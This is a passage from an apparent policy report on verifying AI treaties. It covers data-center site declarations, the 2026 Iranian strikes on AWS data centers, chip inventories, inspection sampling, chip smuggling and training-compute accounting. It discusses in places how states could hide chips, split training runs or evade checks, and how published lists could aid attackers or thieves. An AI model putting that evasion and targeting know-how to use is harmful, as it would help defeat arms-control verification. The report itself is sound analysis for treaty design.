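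The method can also fail. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 GW, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. A treaty partner could therefore use the method to catch a state that declared a 500 MW site as 50 MW, but not one that understated its capacity by 20 percent.

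### Checking a declared list

Given a list of locations, each side has to check the listed sites with satellites and inspectors. It also has to look for undeclared sites, which are facilities that should be on the list but aren't.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), the "six layers" paper, explains why inspecting listed data centers can't make up for failing to look for unlisted ones, or the reverse. A state that wants to cheat will do it wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch nine in ten violations at listed sites but find only one in ten unlisted sites, a cheating state would build an unlisted site, and its chance of being caught would be about one in ten.

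The list makes the second job easier, as START's database did for missiles. A partner that finds a large AI data center only has to show that the site is big enough to be covered and isn't listed, and can do so without knowing what the chips are computing.

For declarations of data-center locations to work, the treaty has to define a site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have a common owner or operator and are near each other, with 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb. Without such a rule, a state could count a large campus as a dozen separate sites, each below the declaration threshold.

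The value of listing a site also depends on when states must list it. Horinger's first building began operating about 20 months after land clearing started. If states had to list a site when they cleared the land, their partners could take images for many months before the first chip was switched on. An unlisted, half-built site would not be evidence of a violation if states only had to list sites when they opened.

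An unlisted building is still weaker evidence than an unlisted missile, because it might be a warehouse or a data center that does ordinary computing. The north zone at Horinger was built alongside the others but lacks the cooling that AI work would require. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification and then investigate the site, before demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in its operation.

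Satellites are also much better at watching a known place than at searching a country. The Federation of American Scientists considers commercial imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, since a determined state could evade both. They would rather rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and tracking chips from the factory. Governments have better satellites than researchers do, but they still need to know where to point them.

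### What publication adds

A treaty partner can do all of this with a confidential list. Publication brings in people who know the places.

Authorities in Memphis had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. An image from October showed 12. Residents could hear and smell the turbines, but they also had to know the limit was 15 to accuse the company of exceeding it. Under a treaty, the equivalent of the permit would be an entry in the public list.

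A public list of data-center sites would let someone living beside an undeclared one notice that it is missing and report it. An electrician who wires a data center also has no reason to report it unless she knows it should be on a list. Baker and colleagues offer a confidential alternative, in which employees could see some of their employer's claims and meet inspectors regularly. Neighbors, journalists and researchers would still be unable to check those claims, and citizens would have to rely on governments to act on what employees report.

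Outsiders would check a public list of American data centers more thoroughly than a Chinese one, because American sites have online permits, local newspapers and residents who can sue. But a Chinese list would contain more that outsiders didn't already know, so it would reassure the public more and also reveal more to a potential attacker. China could reasonably ask for something in return, or for a less precise public list than the American one.

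### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which serves governments and companies. A third AWS facility, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. AWS said a drone had landed nearby.

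*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, disrupted power and further damage from the water used on the fires. People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps, and Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. Service in the UAE was still disrupted on 11 March, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by specialists in the law of war.

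Iranian state media reported that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security found it unclear how a drone strike could identify that role, and pointed out that the law requires an attacker to determine whether a target is military before attacking it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iran's Fars agency went further than other sources by claiming that Iran had also hit the Bahrain facility deliberately.

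Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* lists a missile strike on 11 March, apparently American or Israeli, against a Tehran data center run by the state-owned Bank Sepah. It also cites a Financial Times report that another drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and an Iranian claim to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

Analysts consider it certain or very likely that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites, but they differ on why. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare off foreign investment, to damage or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these buildings. Georgia Tech suggests that the data centers may have been hit simply because they were large, fragile and undefended, since Iran fired thousands of drones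 and missiles at the two countries and also hit hotels and airports.

Data centers are fragile because their chillers and generators stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that destroying some of the chillers could take a data center offline. Security measures such as fences and guards are meant to stop intruders. Winter-Levy and others expect more physical attacks on data centers, and Chris McGuire, a former US official, raised the idea of missile defenses for those in the Middle East.

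### Would secrecy have helped?

Chan reported that Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, only that they are grouped in 39 regions around the world. That is close to a district-level declaration, but it didn't protect the buildings. An IT professor told Chan that such facilities are "hard to hide". Iran could have found the addresses in many ways, and no public evidence shows which it used.

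Keeping the address secret therefore probably wouldn't have helped much. Similarly, an official list would add little to the targeting risk for any site that analysts have already mapped. But a smaller facility that has attracted no attention may still be safer unlisted. Even where each address can be found individually, a list would save an attacker time, which might matter to one with only a few hours to choose targets.

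If RUSI is right, Iran did not know what was running inside the data centers. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, and they can move work between regions. A public declaration that a particular hall was training a country's most advanced model would give an enemy that information, showing which of many similar buildings was worth attacking.

Publicly declaring what a data center is used for could change its legal status. Just Security explains that a data center becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and if damaging it would give the attacker a definite advantage. When in doubt, attackers must presume that it is civilian. A state that publicly declared military work at a site would remove that doubt. Declaring purely civilian work might strengthen the site's protection, but only against enemies who obey the law and believe the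 declaration.

### The argument for leaving sites visible and vulnerable

Some strategists see data centers' vulnerability to attack as useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centers. They advise building large data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

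On this view, a state that puts its data centers in bunkers is preparing to race, while leaving them in the open reassures rivals that they could attack the data centers if the state did race. The MIRI draft's plan to gather chips into declared facilities rests partly on the same reasoning. Baker and colleagues also list cyber or physical attack among the possible responses to a serious violation, and hope that the threat alone would be enough.

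Critics have doubted that a rival could recognize a dangerous project in time, or delay it for long. Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf are relevant to both doubts, though only loosely, since nobody was trying to stop an AI project. Iran apparently didn't know what the data centers were being used for, and customers could move their work elsewhere. A huge training run would be harder to move than a banking app, because few sites are big enough to host it. But a state that feared sabotage could save copies of the model during training and keep spare computing capacity.

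The threat of attack may also lead states to bury or scatter their data centers, which would make an agreement harder to verify. And if both sides' data centers can be destroyed within hours, each side has some reason to strike first in a crisis. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's second condition, under which a deal fails when one side's disclosures make breaking it too attractive.

Even if the deterrence argument is right, it supports only a confidential list. Deterrence requires the United States and China to know where each other's data centers are, but it is no stronger if a terrorist group or a third country at war with one of their allies also knows. Iran was not a party to any AI agreement, and no AI treaty would have restrained it.

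Baker and colleagues argue for confidential exchange on the grounds that the two nuclear powers accepted the same danger when they exchanged the locations of their bases, and that AI states could likewise rely on deterrence and physical protection. The comparison is fair about states' willingness to share locations, but it overstates how well data centers can be protected, since their rooftop chillers are far more fragile than missile silos.

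### Weighing the levels of detail

The evidence on mapping and on the strikes suggests the following assessment of the five levels. This assessment does not appear in any proposal or treaty. The two risk columns show the risk that publication would add, given the information already available.

| Level of detail | Verification | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
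| Site exists | Low: nobody can match a count to a place | Low | Very low | Very low |
| District | Moderate: narrows the search | Moderate | Low for large sites, higher for obscure ones | Very low |
| Coordinates | High: one image can test the entry | High: neighbors can check it | Low for mapped sites, real for others | Low |
| Building plan | High for inspectors looking for hidden rooms | Low | Low for visible equipment, high for internal cabling and security | Low to moderate |
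| Hall and chips | High for inspectors counting chips | Very low | High: shows which hall to hit | High: shows thieves where to go |

A compromise that publishes only each data center's district would come close to publishing coordinates for the biggest sites. Epoch AI needed only the name of a county to find Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Giving only the district protects small or unusual sites, which outsiders would also find hardest to check.

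The parties could publish a commercial site's coordinates at once if its owner or a local authority had already done so, and otherwise give only the district until the location became public. Researchers could then confirm what they had found, and attackers would not be led to anything new. But a company could keep its site off the detailed list by not disclosing the location, so the treaty might set a size above which coordinates were always public.

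Building plans are more useful to inspectors than to the public. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities and visits them during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster of chips. Inspectors could examine the plans on site and leave them there. They could do the same with the layouts of individual halls, which outsiders have little legitimate reason to know.

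### Military and hidden sites

Military data centers are different because they may sit on bases whose layouts are secret, and an enemy may lawfully attack them. Just Security notes that the United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep government data within the country or on Defense Department premises, so at least some sensitive computing takes place at fixed, protected sites. Leaving military sites out of the treaty would create a loophole, since a state could move a forbidden training run to one of them.

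The parties could instead list military sites, with their coordinates, only in the confidential declaration. But this exception would weaken the public list, because a researcher who found a large unlisted data center couldn't tell whether it was a violation or a military site that the treaty partner already knew about. Governments could dismiss any awkward discovery by hinting that the site was secret and properly declared. To prevent this, the treaty partner or a technical body could say whether any reported site was on the confidential list. A "yes" would confirm that the site was sensitive, so the parties might prefer to receive such reports in private and publish only the number of reports they had resolved.

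Hidden sites are even harder to find, especially small ones. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find 10,000. At the rates in the table of five sites, the larger number needs roughly 80 to 210 MW of IT power and the smaller 8 to 21 MW. Sites of the larger size are well within the range that Epoch AI studies. Epoch AI expects to miss many sites under 100 MW, and the smaller ones are far below that, so finding them would depend mostly on governments' own intelligence.

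A state could hide a data center underground, underwater or in a building that looks like a factory. Each option makes satellite images less useful but involves more people. Few companies know how to build an underwater data center, for example, and any of their engineers might reveal the project. Developing AI models there also takes a large staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the people who built and ran the data centers. But a government could use a smaller, closely watched team, and as AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will be in a position to report a violation.

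The biggest gap, which no list of locations can close, is that developers are getting better at spreading a single training run across many smaller clusters. Each cluster could fall below the treaty's threshold and sit in an ordinary building, where satellites and neighbors would have little to notice. To find such a violation, the parties would have to track the chips themselves.

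## Chip inventories

A state could take a thousand AI chips out of a data center in one truck without changing how the building looks from above. To keep track of the chips, a treaty partner would need an inventory with an entry for each one, much as New START had for each missile. New START gave a unique identifier to every missile and heavy bomber it covered, whereas START I gave one only to mobile missiles.

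There are far more AI chips than nuclear launchers and bombers. In March 2012 the United States and Russia together had about 1,900 launchers and heavy bombers under New START, while one of today's biggest AI campuses may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators also constantly install, swap and resell chips.

### One chip from factory to scrap

No treaty defines an entry for a chip, but these five fields would cover most of what inspectors need:

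| Field | Example | What inspectors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Nvidia H100 | Working out the chip's capacity |
| Serial number | The maker's number | Matching the entry to one physical chip |
| Site | Campus, building and hall | Finding the chip |
| Owner | The company that bought it, and the operator if different | Asking about gaps |
| Status | In transit, installed, spare, under repair or retired | Knowing whether it should be there today |

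For an H100 bound for a data center in Texas, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) first produces the silicon. A packaging firm joins the silicon to its memory and tests it. The manufacturer then reports the finished chip's serial number, buyer and destination, which creates an inventory entry with the status "in transit". A server maker mounts the chip in a server, typically with seven others. When the server arrives in Texas, the operator confirms the serial number and the status changes to "installed".

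Two years later, the owner sells the server to a firm in Ohio. The seller reports the departure and the buyer reports the arrival. If the server goes somewhere else, its chips stay "in transit" on the list, and after a few days somebody should ask where they are.

When a chip eventually fails, the operator shouldn't be able to delete its entry, since "scrapped" would be the obvious label for a chip it had sent to a secret site. Inspectors could watch a batch of retired chips being crushed, or the operator could store them until the next visit.

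### Which chips to list

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest threshold. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft's limits on training help explain such a low number. The draft would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. At half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the higher one. A hundred such clusters working together could reach the higher limit in about two weeks. A cluster of fewer than 16 H100s is too slow to matter much unless someone links it with a great many others.

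But a threshold of 16 would also apply to university departments, hospitals and small companies, and Baker and colleagues want to leave activity on that scale alone. Their "six layers" cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, although the researchers also want states to check that nobody has a large collection of chips spread over many places.

A US export rule from November 2026 falls between the two proposals. It applies to data centers that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure the US government uses to compare chips. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites networked so they can share work. An AI treaty could do the same, since a state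 could otherwise split a forbidden cluster into groups of 15 chips and connect them by cable.

The parties could also use two thresholds. Sites with several hundred chips or more would report every serial number and every change, while smaller owners would report only purchases and sales. The smaller owners' chips would still be in the manufacturers' records.

### How soon to report a change

New START gave each side five days to report most changes in its database. The MIRI draft would have parties update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Under the November 2026 rule, US exporters that ship chips to American-owned sites in certain countries must report by the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

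For a site that adds 2,000 chips a week, the table shows how many chips could legally be running there before they appeared on the list.

| Longest delay | Precedent | Chips installed but not yet listed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | New START | About 1,400 |
| About a month | US exporters' reports, as described by Katten | About 8,700 |
| 90 days | Register updates proposed by Scher and colleagues | About 25,700 |

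Whether the delay matters depends on what the new chips could do in the meantime. The time they need to break a training limit is:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of full speed)

Running at half speed, one week's delivery of 2,000 H100s performs about 10^18 operations per second and would reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP in just under 12 days. A forbidden run could therefore be completed on chips not yet on the list if updates were delayed by 90 days, but not if they were delayed by only five. If the treaty set its limit at 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need more than three years to reach it, and quarterly updates might be enough.

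Five days therefore seems about right for a strict treaty, but updates would need to come in one weekly or twice-weekly file for the whole site, since a separate message for every chip would be unmanageable. Many of the updates would be for repairs. If 2 percent of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 chips replaces about 40 a week. The operator could list its spares in advance, so that a repair changed the status of two entries without adding any.

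Moving chips between sites calls for advance notice, much as New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who knows or suspects that American AI chips are headed for misuse to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them, as Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025) reported. Few operators could tolerate a wait that long for ordinary transfers.

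A chip can also change its use without moving. Under the November rule, a foreign data center that starts renting its American chips to a Chinese company above the threshold has made a "transfer", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). An inventory that lists only site and owner would not record this change, so the parties might add a field for any customer that rents most of a cluster.

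### Two checks at a listed site

If a declaration gives only a total for each site, the host could move chips from one building to the next while inspectors are counting. Serial numbers prevent this, because a chip moved from the first building would not be on the second building's list. They also let inspectors check a sample instead of every chip.

Suppose a state lists 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors pick entries at random and ask to see those chips. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being present. The chance that all of 300 picks are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

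1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, they need about 3 divided by that share, or 300 checks if 1 percent are missing. Large sites therefore need few checks for their size, but a large country can hide more chips. In a national list of 5 million chips, 1 percent is 50,000. If only 1,000 were missing, 300 checks would find a gap about 6 percent of the time, and inspectors would need roughly 15,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

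The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently. Chips usually sit eight to a server, and someone diverting them would probably take whole servers. If inspectors saved time by opening 38 servers and reading every chip inside, they would see 304 chips but have only about a 32 percent chance of finding a gap. They should check one chip in each of 300 servers instead.

A single mismatch doesn't prove cheating. If half a percent of entries are wrong because of clerical errors, checking 300 entries at an honest site will turn up at least one mistake 78 percent of the time. The parties would have to agree on a normal error rate and treat anything well above it as a reason to investigate.

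Inspectors must choose the sample after the host has handed over its current list and stopped moving chips. Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Act, a bill in the US Congress that lists "periodic" audits as one way to check on exported chips. Rehman points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move incriminating items before the auditors come. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors would recognize the point.

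A host could also put the right label on the wrong chip. Inspectors can guard against that by reading the number electronically and having the chip run a test. The secret key that Scher and Thiergart wanted to use for locating chips would also help, if manufacturers could stop anyone from extracting it.

Inspectors can't find unlisted chips by checking that the listed ones are present. They also have to pick installed chips at random in the halls and look them up on the list. If a site has all 10,000 chips on its list plus 2,000 others, one in six installed chips is unlisted, and 17 random picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Under a treaty that limits AI development, hiding extra chips is probably more tempting than listing chips that don't exist, so checking installed chips against the list deserves at least as much time as checking the list against the chips.

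### Matching the list with the factories

Neither check would find a chip in a building that inspectors never enter. For that, the parties have to start with how many chips exist:

unaccounted chips = made + imported − exported − retired − listed

If a country's factories and suppliers delivered a million chips, and it exported 250,000, destroyed 30,000 and listed 700,000 in its inventory, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. At half speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. The partner could detect the shortfall from totals alone, but it would need serial numbers to know which chips were missing and who had them last.

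Scher and colleagues count on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips to keep track of new production. The United States already regulates the foundries and packaging firms where such a record would start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, set out extra checks for them in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A stricter rule from November 2026 requires these firms to have a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the chip's designer has an approved or authorized status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firms must therefore know whose chips they are handling, though neither rule creates a public or international register.

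Sales records don't reliably show where chips end up. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global chip revenue in 2025 statistics, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The manufacturer's entry would have to trace each chip through every distributor and server maker to its final site.

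American officials can't simply ask the factory about chips made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend series. China would have to share production records, and the United States would want a way to check them. Monitors could count packages at the exit of each packaging plant, using the same approach as the sensor that US negotiators devised for a Soviet missile factory. China would surely ask for the same at plants that package Nvidia's chips, and many of those plants are in countries that might not be parties to the treaty.

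Chips that left the factory before the treaty are harder to track. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them through mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. These methods are less systematic than matching serial numbers, so older chips would remain the weakest part of any inventory.

### Smuggling and the new American rules

Smuggled chips are a large part of that old stock, and nobody outside the trade knows how many there are. The US government has published individual cases but does not seem to have published an estimate of the total. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the 2025 price, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, or fewer if the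 smugglers charged a premium.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to a congressional committee's press release reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Each billion dollars would buy roughly 32,000 H100s. A November 2025 indictment concerned chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia. These are accusations, and prosecutors can charge only the cases they discover, so they are evidence that smuggling is substantial but not a measure of its total size.

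The November 2026 rule is the government's latest response. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes two main requirements:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter files the monthly reports.
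- Exporters also need a license for any data center in the world if they know that it gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than the 12 million units of access.

Data centers that already have such customers must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, although it is unclear exactly which of them the rule covers. If a data center won't give the exporter enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed under US law to know of a forbidden use. US officials similarly treated Iraq's refusals in the 1990s as grounds for suspicion.

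Some governments are starting to keep their own inventories. Wong said that Singapore tracks the chips used in the country and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in its data centers. He offered to help American officials check them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Both countries are acting under American pressure and for their own reasons, but their efforts are evidence that governments can collect the data.

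The US Congress was close to requiring checks on where exported chips are. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism can be inspections, statements by the companies, or signals that a chip sends to show its location, so electronic tracking is optional.

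Accounts conflict on whether the last option is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation. Even if Foster is right, a method that catches ordinary smugglers might fail against a government that owns the building and the network.

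Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense bill. It was not yet law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it is going to.

### When an honest entry is an admission

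A Chinese inventory with accurate serial numbers would list chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, a problem that START's negotiators didn't have. The United States could look up each number in Nvidia's records, find the first buyer and trace the chip through the dealers who passed it on. Besides embarrassing China, this would let the United States close the routes and prosecute the people involved.

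China could avoid this by leaving the smuggled chips off the list. But it would then have to keep them at undeclared sites or hide them at declared ones, which would violate the treaty from the start even if China meant to obey every limit on training. Its treaty partner would have no way to tell whether China was hiding the chips to avoid embarrassment over the smuggling or to run a secret AI project.

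Some advanced American chips in China are legal. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched license applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Eastland, Nvidia sold licensed H200 chips to China for a time but has stopped. An entry that lists only "H200" could therefore refer to a lawful purchase, and the serial number would establish whether it does.

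Leaving a chip's origin off the declaration would do little on its own to hide it, because anyone with the manufacturer's records can work it out from the serial number. For models that the United States never licensed for China, the chip type is enough to reveal it.

The parties could hide the chips' origin more thoroughly by replacing the manufacturer's serial numbers. At the first inspection, inspectors would tag each chip with a new treaty number, and the entry would give its capacity in H100-equivalents instead of its model. Both sampling checks would still work. But removing the serial numbers that expose smuggling would also prevent the parties from matching listed chips with factory shipments, which is their main routine method for noticing chips at undeclared sites.

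A technical body could privately match the manufacturers' records against the Chinese list and report only how many chips it couldn't match. The MIRI draft currently rules this out because its technical body passes everything to the United States and China. The draft would need an exception for serial numbers, and China would have to trust the body to keep American officials from seeing them.

Another remedy is an amnesty. The parties could promise not to use the first declaration for prosecutions, sanctions or export-control penalties, and to count every chip declared by a certain date as lawful. Chips found later without a factory record would be violations. The United States would be rewarding past smuggling, and if negotiators announced the date in advance, smugglers would rush to move chips before then. The promise would also be hard to enforce, since an investigator who had read the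 declaration could claim to have found a dealer some other way.

US export law already has a limited procedure for admitting violations. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says that companies which read an existing control too narrowly should submit a "voluntary self disclosure". Katten advises its clients to talk to a lawyer first. If companies hesitate to admit violations to the regulator that licenses them, a government is very unlikely to do so to a rival without firm guarantees.

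Baker and colleagues suggest a bigger bargain, though for a different purpose. If states could verify how exported chips were used, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and its companies could earn more. Looser export controls would also make an honest Chinese inventory less damaging, because fewer entries would show a continuing breach of the controls and there would be less smuggling to protect.

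The most workable arrangement is probably to grant an amnesty for existing chips and give them new treaty tags, then use manufacturers' serial numbers for everything made afterwards. Old chips at undeclared sites would escape the matching, but that gap would shrink as they failed or became obsolete. Verification would be weaker for the first several years, when trust is likely to be lowest. An American government would also find it very hard to win domestic support for the amnesty when Congress is about to tighten the controls.

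### What to publish

Publishing the full chip inventory would do little to reassure the public. People who live near a data center can check whether it is on a list of sites, but they can't go inside to check serial numbers, so they would have to trust the inspectors whether or not the inventory was published.

The risks are much greater. A server with eight H100s was worth about $250,000 in 2025. Thieves could use the status field to find chips in storage or on the road, where they are easiest to steal. Smugglers could see which small owners had old chips to sell. They could also copy a valid number from the list onto an illicit chip, as car thieves do with license plates. A saboteur would learn which building had the newest hardware, and a hacker could look for a building whose chips had a known flaw.

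Publishing the inventories would also make the admission problem worse. In a confidential exchange, only the US government would learn which Chinese companies held restricted chips. If the list were public, Congress, journalists and the authorities in Singapore or Malaysia would know too, and an American president who wanted to honor an amnesty would be under constant pressure to break it. Commercial owners object because rivals could infer a company's plans from the number and type of chips it had bought.

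A rough figure for each large site is less sensitive. Outsiders already estimate the capacity of many sites from their power and cooling, so a published range, such as 50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, would add little to what a thief or attacker could find out. Researchers could still compare the range with their own estimates. Even a range could draw unwelcome attention to small or obscure sites.

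The parties could also publish how many inventory entries inspectors sampled, at how many sites, how many gaps they found, and how many of those gaps had been explained. Unlike the inventory itself, these figures would be direct evidence of whether the treaty was working. The serial numbers of chips reported as stolen could be public too. They would not reveal any working site, and buyers of second-hand chips could check them before paying. However, a state might be slow to report thefts if its partner was likely to suspect it of moving the chips to a secret site.

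## Training-run compute

A data center can hold exactly the chips listed in its inventory and still violate a treaty by using them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors have nothing to count once the run is over, because it produces a file and its only physical trace is that many chips were busy for some time. A declaration of training compute reports how the chips were used during that time.

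### What a state would declare

An entry for one run could contain:

- the total FLOP, as an estimate beforehand and as a final figure afterwards
- the start and end dates
- the site, or all the sites if the run was spread over several
- the number and type of chips, and the number format they computed in
- whether it was pre-training or post-training, and which model it started from.

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a developer sets a new model's parameters using a very large dataset. Post-training is any later training, for example to make the model follow instructions or solve mathematical problems.

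The MIRI draft requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24, with a lower ban of 10^23 for post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. A treaty could not recall those files, but it could stop people from making large improvements to them, so any training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training.

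These limits apply to each run separately, so a developer could carry out ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, each below the limit, and add 9 × 10^23 FLOP in total. If each entry named the starting model, the parties could keep a running total and apply the limit to it.

The draft also requires states to report a run before it starts. Inspectors would check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model or order a pause. Developers often change a run while it is under way, so the technical body would agree in advance on small changes they could make. These requirements go well beyond START's rules for flight tests, which required notice but not the other side's permission.

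### From chips and days to FLOP

The formula for the time needed to reach a training limit, turned around, gives the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from under 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work, and that developers commonly reach about 50 percent in training.

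Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so at the same utilization the site would do about 6.2 × 10^26 operations. The parties therefore need a rule for counting operations on numbers of different lengths. The MIRI draft uses either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to shorter numbers.

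This table shows how quickly the example site would reach various limits, using 16-bit numbers.

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Time the site needs | Share of its 90-day output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft, approval required | 4 minutes | 0.003% |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, ban on post-training | 42 minutes | 0.03% |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, general ban | 7 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | EU notification duty | 3 days | 3% |
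| 10^26 | US reporting rule of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 29 days | 33% |

### Making the hours add up

A treaty partner can't observe FLOP directly, but it knows from the inventory how many chips a site has. Every hour of every chip has to go somewhere:

chips × hours = training + inference + other work + idle time + unexplained

Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues call it, checks whether a state's declared training runs, inference and other work account for the use of its chips. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions, and other work might include weather simulations. This check gives the confidential declaration much of its value, because a state that hides a training run must also invent another use for the chips involved.

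Over 90 days, the example site has 216 million chip-hours available. Suppose the state declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, a chip does about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run accounts for 140 million chip-hours. The state also declares 50 million chip-hours for inference and 10 million as idle. That leaves about 16 million (7 percent) unexplained, enough for another 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

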